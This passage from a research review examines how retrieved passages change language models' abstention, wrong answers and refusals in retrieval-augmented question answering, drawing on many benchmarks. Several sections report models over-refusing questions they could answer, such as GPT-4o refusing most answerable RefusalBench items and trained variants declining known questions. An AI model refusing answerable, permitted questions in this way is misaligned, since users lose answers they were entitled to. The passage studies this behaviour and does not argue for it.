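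GPT-4 Turbo gave more wrong answers with passages only partly because it answered more questions. If it had answered that larger number with its closed-book accuracy, 18.4% of its replies would have been wrong, instead of 28.2%. Some of that gap is expected, because the additional questions were presumably ones it found hard. Mixtral also gave many more wrong answers with passages, but it was right on about the same share of the questions it answered. Falcon was right on a larger share.

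CRAG doesn't report how many of the extra wrong answers came from insufficient context. Yang and colleagues attribute them to irrelevant search results, which is plausible. They estimate that the top five pages contained the answer to about 69% of questions. The share of questions with insufficient passages was probably larger than the remaining 31%, since the models saw only the first 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of the retrieved text, depending on the model. But the extra wrong answers also include any that came from misreading a passage that did contain the answer.

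With better retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo gave more right answers, but it still gave more wrong answers than it did closed-book. When the researchers added facts from a structured database, it was right on 41.3% of questions and wrong on 25.1%. When they also added 50 web pages, it was right on 43.6% and wrong on 30.1%. Passages also seem to have helped more when the model knew less about the subject. Among questions built from the database, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 7 points for moderately popular subjects and by 6 for obscure ones, but fell by 4 for the most popular.

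Together with the Gemma result, this makes it less likely that the instructions alone explain the rise in wrong answers, which appeared in both studies. Only Joren and colleagues isolated questions with insufficient context, but they may also have changed the instructions, which Yang and colleagues kept nearly constant. Neither study tested off-topic passages, so their results can't separate the effect of plausible-looking text from the effect of having any text in the prompt.

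### Tests on newer models

The models tested in CRAG date from April 2024 or earlier. No published work seems to repeat either comparison on the leading models of 2026, and the more recent experiments each cover only part of the question.

*Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) tests a Llama vision model on its own and with simple retrieval, using CRAG-MM, a version of the CRAG challenge in which questions come with images. With retrieval, abstentions fell from 15.4% to 9.6%, while right answers rose from 25.0% to 27.9% and wrong answers from 59.6% to 62.5%. These changes are in the same direction as CRAG's, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 104 questions. If so, the model abstained six fewer times with retrieval, and gave three more right answers and three more wrong ones.

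A much larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 35 open-weight models with documents of different lengths, but never without documents. At 128,000 tokens, the best model made up answers 3.19% of the time, nearly three times the lowest rate with shorter documents. Only 5 of the 26 models tested at that length stayed below 10%. Current models can evidently still invent answers when given documents, but the study doesn't establish whether they would have abstained without them.

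The multiple-choice experiment by Wang and colleagues does include a closed-book condition. It tests six open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, all with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each model, the researchers took the questions it answered correctly without a passage and added a passage that was true and on topic but insufficient to answer the question, because it was about the wrong year, place or entity. For instance, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 might come with the figure for 1 January 2016.

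The models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the passage on 29.3% of these questions and abstained on 12.2%. Some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses, but luck alone would have spread the later errors over all three wrong options instead of concentrating them on the one in the passage. Because the models had answered all of these questions correctly closed-book, the experiment could not show passages turning abstentions into wrong answers. It shows that an insufficient passage can also cause wrong answers by leading models to abandon right ones.

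## Counting refusals across open and proprietary models

Most tests of abstention in RAG have no closed-book condition, so they cannot show whether retrieved passages made a model more willing to answer. Researchers give the model only passages that lack the answer and report how often it declines, called the rejection rate. They have tested far more models this way than with and without passages, so these tests provide most of the evidence on whether open-weight models abstain less than proprietary ones.

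### What a rejection rate measures

A model that refuses to answer 45% of questions when given retrieved passages has become more cautious if it would have refused 20% without them, but less cautious if it would have refused 80%.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) show that an abstention rate measured with retrieved passages can be misleading without a closed-book rate for comparison. They tested 27 models on 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after 31 March 2025, using passages from the game's wiki as it stood on that date. On average, the models abstained 56.4% of the time with five passages per question, but only 17.1% of the time closed-book. Thirteen of the models ran both with and without a step-by-step "thinking" mode, which made 40 configurations in all. Passages significantly raised abstention in 38 of them and significantly lowered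 it in none.

This is the opposite of the pattern in CRAG, where all eight models abstained less with passages. One possible reason is that the wiki passages make it clear that the answer is missing. A typical question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved passages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, and Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained, pointing out that the text listed only those. Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of 8 points closed-book (the answer is 4) but abstained with passages. In 33 of the 40 configurations, passages raised abstention on these questions and also led the model to attempt more of the 700 questions that the wiki did answer, so the models did not just become more reluctant in general.

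*DeclineCraft* defines abstention strictly. If a model replies that copper horse armour does not exist, the researchers classify the reply as a "premise denial" rather than an abstention, because the model has no way of knowing that. Counting such replies as abstentions does not change the finding about retrieval.

A model may also answer correctly from training, so designers of rejection tests often ask about things it is unlikely to have seen, such as recent news.

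### The first counts

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rejection test as part of the RGB benchmark. ChatGPT drafted questions and answers from recent news articles, and the researchers checked them. For each question, they fetched ten web pages through Google, cut the text into chunks of up to 300 tokens and kept the 30 chunks that best matched the question, along with Google's own snippets. They then sorted these texts by whether they contained the answer. In the rejection test, a model received five texts that did not contain it.

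These "noise" passages are therefore on topic, and many come close to answering the question. One question was which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics. The correct answer is Norway, but ChatGLM2-6B output Germany, using a passage about the 2018 games.

Chen and colleagues instructed the models to reply with a set sentence when the documents lacked the answer. They counted rejections in two ways, by looking for that exact sentence and by asking ChatGPT whether the reply contained any sign of rejection. The table gives both rates as percentages of 300 questions per language.

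| Model | English, exact | English, judge | Chinese, exact | Chinese, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.7 | 45.0 | 5.3 | 43.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 17.0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.3 | 41.3 | 6.3 | 36.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.0 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.0 | 35.7 | 8.7 | 25.3 |
| BELLE-7B | 5.7 | 32.3 | 5.3 | 13.7 |

ChatGPT had the highest refusal rates, 45% in English and 43.3% in Chinese, when ChatGPT was also the judge. When only the exact refusal wording counted, the open-weight Qwen-7B-Chat led in both languages. ChatGPT's Chinese rate was eight times as high under the judge as under exact matching, so it usually declined in its own words. Exact matching therefore mostly measured whether a model followed the format. The judge may have counted too many refusals, because a reply that mentions missing information and then answers anyway still contains a sign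 of rejection.

ChatGPT refused 135 of the 300 English questions and ChatGLM2-6B refused 124, a difference of only 11. By McNemar's test, that difference is significant only if the two models behaved differently on at most 31 questions. Two models that refused independently of each other at rates near 43% would probably differ on many more.

Chen and colleagues argue that abstaining is harder for a model with retrieved documents than without them, because relevant documents can mislead it. This may be true, but their figures do not support it, because they did not run the rejection test without documents.

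The way a system presents retrieved text can matter more than the choice of model. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) compares five set-ups, including some that turn the retrieved text into a graph of linked facts. GPT-4o-mini rejected 12.66% of questions in the worst set-up and 42.66% in the best. That 30-point gap is wider than the 20-point gap between the best and worst models in RGB's English test, as scored by the judge.

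### Two kinds of error

The next two tests also include questions whose passages contain the answer, which exposes models that decline whatever they read.

In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) built such a test, NoMIRACL, in 18 languages. They hired 31 native speakers to read the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and write a question prompted by each excerpt. A search system then retrieved up to ten passages for each question, and the annotators marked each passage as relevant or not. NoMIRACL puts questions with no relevant passage in one set and those with at least one in another. When reviewers relabelled a sample, they agreed with just over 80% of the original labels.

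The models only had to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". The researchers define the hallucination rate as the share of questions with no relevant passage for which the model said yes. The error rate is the share of questions with a relevant passage for which the model failed to recognise that the answer was there. Neither rate measures wrong answers, because the models did not have to answer the questions. A model that wrongly says yes might still detect that the passages lack the answer when it tries to write one.

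Averaged over the 18 languages, the hallucination rates of Llama 2, Orca-2 and Aya-101 were all above 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest rate, 17.4%, followed by Llama 3 8B at 26.8%, while GPT-4's was 35.5%. But Mixtral and Llama 3 8B also missed more than 40% of the answers that were present, whereas Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o missed fewer than 10%. Llama 2 70B missed so few because it reported that an answer was present in almost every case. Aya-101 did badly on both measures, missing 62.5% of the answers that were present. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues judged that GPT-4 had the best balance between hallucinations and missed answers.

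A single model's hallucination rate could vary widely between languages. GPT-3.5's was 25.2% in Swahili and 95.2% in Bengali. Across all the models, rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers suspect that the small Wikipedias in those languages contain few passages that seem relevant but don't answer the question, so the retrieved passages are more obviously irrelevant.

Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, found a similar trade-off in models that had to produce answers. They retrieved the top five Wikipedia passages for questions from four standard datasets and prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" if they could not find an answer in the passages. They treated a question as unanswerable if none of the five passages contained the text of an accepted answer, which was the case for 32% of the 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows the results for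 those questions.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.8% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 84.3% | 4.7% |
| Orca 2 7B | 11.9% | 82.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.4% | 79.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 25.7% | 73.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.8% | 67.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.1% | 53.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.4% | 47.5% | 0.1% |

Few of the answers were right, so a low rejection rate in this test meant many wrong answers. Gemma abstained most, but it also replied "unanswerable" to 28.6% of the questions whose passages contained the answer, compared with 0.7% for Llama 2 7B.

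Park and Lee probably overcounted wrong answers, because they used string matching both to select the questions and to mark the replies. If a passage words the answer differently from the reference answer, the question counts as unanswerable, and a model that copies the passage's wording counts as wrong. They also asked the questions closed-book, but without the instruction about unanswerable questions, so those runs cannot show how the passages affected abstention.

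### Refusing for the right reason

The more recent *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise what is wrong with their passages. It started with 100 questions with one passage each and 100 harder questions with ten passages each. The leading models in the study could answer the original single-passage questions.

Four models then damaged the questions or passages by following one of 176 written instructions. The instructions cover six kinds of flaw:

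- an ambiguity
- a contradiction, such as revenue of both $10 million and $12 million
- a missing fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail, such as two salaries when the question asks for a city's average income
- a request for an opinion or prediction.

Each flaw comes in three strengths. The mildest leaves the question answerable, so a model should still answer it. An item entered the test only if all four models approved it. A human expert then checked 180 items from each of the two sets and passed 93.1% in the set with one passage per item and 88.3% in the set with ten. The finished sets contain 1,600 and 1,506 items, respectively.

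Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and variants. Each had to answer from the passages alone or reply with a code for the flaw. With one passage, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%.

A refusal counts as correct in these figures only if it carries the right code, so they are not rejection rates. GPT-4o's refusal accuracy with ten passages was 39.9%, but the paper's other figures imply that it refused about 94% of the items it should have refused, usually with the wrong code. It also refused about 89% of the items it should have answered, so its main fault was refusing almost everything. Amazon's Nova Premier refused too little, answering 53.7% of the ten-passage items that called for a refusal.

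The single-passage results show the same split between over-caution and over-confidence. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the items it should have refused, but refused 62.8% of those it should have answered. For o4-mini, the figures were 21.5% and 17.8%. Some of the over-caution may come from the prompt, which forbids outside knowledge and describes seven refusal codes in detail. When Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro used this prompt on their Minecraft questions, it made models decline many that they could have answered.

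Models did best on items with a missing fact, which are the closest to ordinary insufficient context. Given one passage, the leading models refused with the right code 76–98% of the time, far above the rates in RGB. These rates somewhat overstate their skill, because the models also used "information missing" for items with other flaws. When the passage had the wrong level of detail, the best model was right only 31.1% of the time.

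### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to report a rejection rate for the strongest proprietary models of late 2026. The closest is *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which tested eight models on multiple-choice questions and removed the correct option instead of the correct passage. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained on 6.0–6.4% of these questions and the Claude models on 36.1–48.5%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

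*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tests recent open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3.5, on questions about scientific papers, using real search results. These models refused 21–33% of the questions that the papers answer when given retrieved passages, compared with 7–12% when given long stretches of the source text. The researchers attribute the difference to searches that missed the relevant passage. If they are right, many of those refusals were the correct response to insufficient context, although a user would still see a system failing to answer an answerable question. The researchers found the same pattern in the leading models they tested.

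*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports over-refusal rates for proprietary models from 2025. Its 114 questions concern fictional people and events, so models can't answer them from training data. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining, but it also declined 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer. The rate was 8.3% for GPT-4.1, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Open-weight against proprietary models

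The next table compares the highest-scoring open-weight and proprietary models in each test. The figures are rejection rates, but in RefusalBench a rejection counts only if the model also gives the right code.

| Test | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| RGB, English, judge | ChatGPT, 45.0% | ChatGLM2-6B, 41.3% |
| RGB, English, exact wording | ChatGPT, 24.7% | Qwen-7B-Chat, 31.0% |
| NoMIRACL, 18 languages | GPT-4, 64.5% | Mixtral 8x7B, 82.6% |
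| Natural Questions (Park and Lee) | GPT-4o-mini, 44.1% | Gemma 7B, 52.4% |
| RefusalBench, one passage | Claude 4 Sonnet, 73.0% | DeepSeek-R1, 62.3% |
| RefusalBench, ten passages | Claude 4 Opus, 45.9% | DeepSeek-R1, 47.4% |

The open-weight model is ahead in four of the six rows, although its lead in the last row is within the margin of error. The comparison favors open-weight models where researchers tested several against one proprietary model, because the best of five or seven has more chances to score well. In RGB's English test, the five open-weight models averaged 33.5% as scored by the judge, and ChatGPT got 45%. In Park and Lee's test, the median open-weight model abstained on 17.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini on 44.1%. A typical open-weight model of 2023 or early 2024 therefore abstained less than the proprietary models of the time, but the most cautious ones abstained at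 least as often.

The most cautious open-weight models, such as Gemma 7B and Mixtral, also tended to refuse too much, but so did GPT-4o in *RefusalBench* and Claude Sonnet 4 in *LIT-RAGBench*. When both kinds of error count equally, the gap between open and proprietary models can nearly disappear. On NoMIRACL's English questions, GPT-4 reported an answer in 42.4% of cases where there was none and missed the answer in 4.8% of cases where there was one, an average of 23.6%. Mixtral's figures were 27.2% and 20.8%, an average of 24.0%. GPT-4's better overall balance must therefore come mainly from other languages.

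Neither open nor proprietary models do consistently better in the comparisons with and without passages. In the study by Joren and colleagues, the open-weight Gemma 27B generally gave more wrong answers than the three proprietary models, but it abstained more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro on the small set of passages that people had labelled insufficient. In CRAG, adding passages increased wrong answers less for the open-weight Llama 3 70B than for the proprietary GPT-4 Turbo.

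*ClaimDB* (2026) tests how well models check claims against large databases, and lets them abstain with the verdict "not enough information". Strong open-weight models gave that verdict too often, while leading proprietary models avoided it. This difference accounted for most of the performance gap between the two groups. Searching a database differs from reading passages, but the result makes it hard to argue that open-weight models generally answer when they should abstain.

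### Size, release date and training

Publishing a model's weights does not change its answers, so any difference between open and proprietary models must have another cause. In many of these tests, the most obvious candidate is size. RGB, for example, compared ChatGPT only with models of 6 or 7 billion parameters.

Within a family, larger models often abstain more, but not always. In Park and Lee's test, Llama 2's abstention rate rose from 2.8% at 7 billion parameters to 17.4% at 70 billion, while a similar increase in size added only 3 points for Qwen1.5. In the single-passage test in *RefusalBench*, refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the OLMo 2 family. Only Qwen1.5 stayed below 17% at every size. These results make the abstract's statement that scale does not improve performance too strong. NoMIRACL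 found the opposite pattern for Llama 3, where the 8-billion-parameter model wrongly reported finding an answer less often than the 70-billion one.

Differences in abstention between model families can be larger than the effect of size. Gemma 7B abstained three times as often as Llama 2 70B on the same questions. Across the 20 open-weight models in *DeclineCraft*, the correlation between total parameters and abstention with passages was −0.24, which is not significant. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.45 would have been significant, so the study cannot rule out a moderate effect. Larger models tended to be more accurate on the answerable questions, with a correlation of 0.60.

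Release date does not predict abstention any better. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro found a correlation of −0.16 between release month and abstention across all 27 models, again not significant. Some newer families, such as Qwen3.5, often declared that the unfamiliar item did not exist, which the strict definition does not count as abstention. Counting these denials as abstentions changes the finding about release dates. Individual makers have improved on particular tests. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 100 questions with no supporting text and an instruction to abstain. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62, and the later GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100. But *Arctic Questions* found a gap of 63 points between models that OpenAI released in the same year.

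Training has the clearest effect, because researchers can change it while keeping model size fixed. Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models trained only on example replies with versions also trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The versions trained on pairs had higher refusal accuracy at every size, and 3.4 times as high at 7 billion parameters. An ordinary model update may also change how often a model refuses. The NoMIRACL paper contains two sets of English figures for Mistral 7B. In one, the model wrongly identified an answer 8.0% of the time and missed one 60.8% of the time. In the other, for version 0.3, those figures are 42.8% and 8.0%. If the first set comes from an earlier version, as seems likely, the update turned a very cautious model into one that too readily identified answers, without changing its size.

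Training a model to abstain can work, but the model may also decline answerable questions. In *DeclineCraft*, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5 3B abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions when it had passages. A version trained to abstain, called Trust-Align, did so on 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues had less success when they trained two models on part of NoMIRACL. Llama 3 8B then missed fewer answers but more often claimed to find one that wasn't there, and its hallucination rate rose from 26.8% to 44.7%. Mistral 7B made both kinds of error more often.

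## Checking the effect of instructions and off-topic passages

Retrieved passages can also make a model abstain more. Off-topic passages raised abstention in every model tested both with and without them. Telling models to answer only from the passages also makes most of them abstain more when the passages lack the answer. If models may also use their own knowledge, on-topic but insufficient passages can raise or lower abstention. They lower it most when they appear to state an answer.

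### The same prompt with different passages

One of the oldest experiments is the closest to the four-condition test. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, asked five models 500 questions from Natural Questions, first without passages and then with ten Wikipedia passages of various kinds. The prompts had nearly the same wording in every condition. Each asked whether the model could answer, and told it to give a short answer if so and "Unknown" if not. The prompts with passages let the model use either the passages or its own knowledge.

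The off-topic passages were chosen at random from all of Wikipedia. The loosely related ones came from anywhere in the top 100 search results, and the closely related ones were the highest-ranked results that did not contain the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | No passages | Off-topic | Loosely related, no answer | Closely related, no answer | With the answer |
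|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 29.2 | 88.4 | 41.4 | 18.0 | 15.8 |
| ChatGPT | 57.4 | 91.0 | 60.2 | 42.0 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 39.2 | 15.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.6 | 93.4 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 18.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 98.4 | 76.8 | 58.4 | 39.6 |

Off-topic passages raised abstention in all five models, by 29 to 87 percentage points. As the passages became more relevant, abstention fell at every step in every row. The models were therefore responding to the content of the passages, not just to the presence of text in the prompt.

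Closely related passages that lacked the answer made some models abstain less and others more. Compared with no passages, abstention fell by 11 points for GPT-3 and 15 for ChatGPT, but rose by 24 for both GPT-4 and Llama 2. None of these four changes could plausibly be due to chance, regardless of how the responses to individual questions changed. The direction for Mistral is unclear because the paper gives two closed-book abstention rates for it, one of them 49.8%. Each rate agrees with the accuracy results printed beside it, so the researchers probably ran the test twice. Abstention with passages was 11 points lower than in one run and 9 points higher than in the other.

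Ren and colleagues also made the models answer every question in a separate run, which gives an estimate of how often each model chose to answer a question it would have got wrong. With closely related passages, these cases rose from 24% to 48% of all questions for ChatGPT and from 48% to 73% for GPT-3, but fell from 52% to 49% for GPT-4 and from 77% to 63% for Llama 2. The true shares are probably lower, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Even so, the same passages and prompt made the problem worse in two models and reduced it in the other two.

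The effect of retrieved text on abstention can depend heavily on the test. Without retrieved text, Llama 2 7B abstained on 6.6% of questions in Ren and colleagues' test and 6.7% in CRAG. With ordinary search results, its abstention rate rose to 24.8% in Ren and colleagues' test but fell to 0.5% in CRAG. The tests used different questions, passages and instructions, so the cause is uncertain. CRAG told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, while Ren and colleagues first asked it whether it could answer.

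### Refusing questions the model can answer

Extra abstention is useful if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, examines whether the extra abstentions occur on the right questions. They tested Qwen models on Chinese questions and Llama models on English ones, mainly at around 7 billion parameters. For each model, they first classified the questions as highly known, maybe known, weakly known or unknown, based on how reliably the model answered them. In their view, a model should answer the first two kinds and refuse the others.

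They then varied the mix of supporting and irrelevant passages. They used a search system to pick "irrelevant" passages that resembled the question, so these passages correspond to the on-topic but insufficient condition rather than to off-topic text.

When all the passages were irrelevant, refusals rose at all four levels of knowledge, including on highly known questions. Qwen2.5-7B refused 2.7% of questions without passages and 36.3% with ten irrelevant ones. When one of the ten supported the answer, it refused no questions. The published rates fit a test of 300 questions, 152 of which the model should have answered, and imply the following counts.

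| Questions | Passages | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer (152) | None | 119 | 33 | 0 |
| Should answer (152) | Ten irrelevant | 22 | 76 | 54 |
| Should answer (152) | One supporting, nine irrelevant | 150 | 2 | 0 |
| Should refuse (148) | None | 1 | 139 | 8 |
| Should refuse (148) | Ten irrelevant | 10 | 83 | 55 |
| Should refuse (148) | One supporting, nine irrelevant | 109 | 39 | 0 |

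Given ten irrelevant passages, Qwen refused 36% of the questions it should have answered and 37% of those it should have refused, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it knew the answer.

The passages did more harm by causing wrong answers to known questions than by causing the over-refusal that Zhou and colleagues emphasise. Wrong answers to known questions rose from 33 to 76, while wrong answers to the other questions fell from 139 to 83. Overall, the model gave 88 fewer right answers and only 13 fewer wrong ones. Judged by its refusal rate alone, the model would seem to have become more careful with the passages.

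Training changed this behaviour, but not always for the better. One method, R-tuning, trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong without passages. With ten irrelevant passages, the trained model refused 68% of the questions it should have answered, up from 36%. A second method put irrelevant passages into the training prompts and trained the model to refuse only the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In the same test, this cut wrongful refusals to 27% and raised the number of right answers from 32 to 100. But when one passage supported the answer, this version refused 23% of all questions, and its right answers fell from 259 to 193.

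### Orders to answer only from the passages

The most extreme result comes from a control condition in Fasolino's study, which used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a small computer. The model was instructed to answer only from the context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs.

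The 147 runs covered only 37 different questions, so the abstention rate on similar questions could be as low as about 92%. More importantly, the instructions required the model to abstain. The control shows that the model followed an instruction to ignore its own knowledge, but not how much the off-topic passages contributed. The passages might have had a large effect without that instruction, since Llama 2 abstained on 93.4% of questions with off-topic passages when it was allowed to use its own knowledge.

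Fasolino also reports that the model answered correctly in 77.6% of runs with ordinary retrieved passages, down from 83.7% closed-book. Wrong answers also fell, from about 16% to 10%, because the model abstained in 12.2% of runs. Whether the model did worse overall with the passages depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

Models can become less reliable at following an instruction to abstain when they are given more passages. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models the same questions under three instructions. One told the model to use only the passages and to answer "I don't know" if they didn't help. Another told it to use the passages first and its own knowledge second, and the third reversed that order. Under the first instruction, with only off-topic passages, the Qwen models did almost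 equally well with one passage and with 32, while the Llama models' score fell by up to 60 points as passages were added. The scoring may explain part of that fall, because a question counted only if the model could also answer it when one of the passages was relevant.

The instruction to use only the passages also caused models to refuse when the passages contained the answer. It lowered accuracy by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA. Wu and colleagues sampled cases in which a model failed under this instruction but succeeded under the other instructions. The model answered "I don't know" in 52–98% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset.

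Allowing the models to use other knowledge did not reliably prevent wrong answers when the passages were off-topic. The models often replied "no", "none" or "0", apparently because of the irrelevant text. A lenient judge could mistake some of these wrong answers for abstentions.

### What a stricter instruction costs

Wang and colleagues reran their multiple-choice test, MisleadQA, with the same questions and passages but a stricter instruction. As before, the figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly without a passage. Each passage states a true fact about the wrong year, place or entity, which suggests a wrong answer.

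The first prompt gave no instructions for using the passage. The second, called context-faithful, told the model to use only evidence about the exact case in the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence could not settle the question. The table gives the average percentages for the six models.

| Instruction | Right | Wrong answer from the passage | Other wrong answer | Abstained |
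|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about the passage | 56.84 | 29.26 | 1.73 | 12.17 |
| Context-faithful | 6.99 | 15.06 | 0.10 | 77.85 |

About three-quarters of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. The stricter instruction would therefore improve the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about three times the credit for a right one. A company that needs every answer to come from its documents might still prefer the stricter instruction, since the passage did not support the right answers that the models gave up.

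When the passage contained the answer, the instruction raised abstention only from 0.16% to 0.80%, so it did not make the models refuse indiscriminately. But right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.3% because models chose wrong options, most often the two smaller Qwen3 models. When the passage was about the wrong case, five of the six models mostly followed the instruction, abstaining on 78–94% of the questions. OLMo 2 13B abstained on only 28.7% and still took the wrong answer from the passage on 62.6%.

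Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether such passages applied to the question. The models' answers were a poor guide to how they would respond to the stricter instruction. Llama 3.1 8B identified the mismatch in only 65 of 200 cases, yet abstained on 93.7% of questions in the main test. OLMo identified it in 108 cases.

### Telling the prompt from the system

The effect of different instructions can be mistaken for a difference between retrieval systems. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rates on RGB's questions varied by 30 points across five set-ups. The baseline gave the model plain text, while the other four used a graph of linked facts, each with a different prompt.

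The lowest and highest rates both came from graph set-ups, so the gap comes mainly from the prompts. The set-up with the lowest rate used the graph software's default prompt, while the one with the highest used a prompt with instructions to answer from the documents, ignore irrelevant material and decline if the information was insufficient.

The fairest test of the graph's effect compares the baseline with the graph set-up that used an adapted version of RGB's prompt. The graph version rejected fewer questions, so the change of system seems to have lowered rejection, by less than 30 points. Comparing the baseline only with the best graph set-up would have suggested instead that graphs make models more cautious.

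Earlier messages in a conversation can act like instructions too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how a conversation presented a prior answer. With neutral evidence, a confident statement in the assistant's voice lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points compared with no prior answer. When a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5. Some of that rise may come from the scoring, because the user asked the model to confirm the claim, and the researchers counted an inability to do so as abstention.

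### When passages come close to an answer

Some passages about the right subject discourage abstention more than others. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases. One question asks which disease lovastatin treats (familial hyperlipidemia). A page may name that disease, name only the broader category, hyperlipidemia, or discuss the drug without mentioning either. The models could choose "Not enough information to tell" with or without a page.

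Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with closed-book answering. Pages that gave a partial answer, naming only the family, raised it by 14.7 points, about half as much.

The questions differed between these groups, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited pages that did name the disease. Replacing the disease's name with the name of its family reduced abstention by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence that named it. The question and the rest of the page stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the hint. Adding an instruction to abstain when a page named only a broad category did not solve the problem, so a direct instruction may fail if the passage seems to offer most of an answer.

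The results for the Minecraft questions in *DeclineCraft* follow a similar pattern. Passages greatly raised abstention overall, even though the models could also use their own knowledge. But Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro found that some attempts to improve the search weakened the effect. Rewriting the search query and re-ranking the results by relevance lowered abstention on unanswerable questions in all 12 models tested. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered it on average.

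Each of those questions begins with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which tends to make the search return passages about familiar parts of the game. Removing the scenes increased abstention in all ten models tested. But the removal changed both the search query and the prompt, so the change in passages may not explain the whole increase.

Newer models can also abstain much more when given passages. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that adding the top five search results raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. It suggests that the models treated the retrieved abstracts as authoritative and declined to answer if a value was missing from them. A third model gave no final answer on 162 of 199 questions with the same set-up. A tester should count such blanks separately, since they may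 be a system fault and not a decision to abstain.

Passages written to answer the question instead made the models abstain less. Ren and colleagues also had ChatGPT write supporting documents for 500 HotpotQA questions, rather than retrieving them from Wikipedia. With these documents, ChatGPT's abstention rate fell from 78.4% to 11.2% and GPT-4's from 54.8% to 8.8%. The documents contained the right answer for only 38% of the questions, and only 29% of the answers ChatGPT attempted and 32% of those GPT-4 attempted were right. Wikipedia passages from the better of the two search systems contained the answer for 51% of the questions, but with them ChatGPT still abstained on 58.4% and GPT-4 on 37.0%.

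## Measuring confidence in wrong answers

A few studies directly measure how confident a model is in its wrong answers. In the most careful of them, a small Qwen model stated slightly more confidence in its wrong answers when it could search, and more still after it was trained to search. Results for other models vary by model and by how the researchers measured confidence. Several studies report only calibration error, which can rise even when a model becomes less confident in its mistakes.

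### Three measures of confidence

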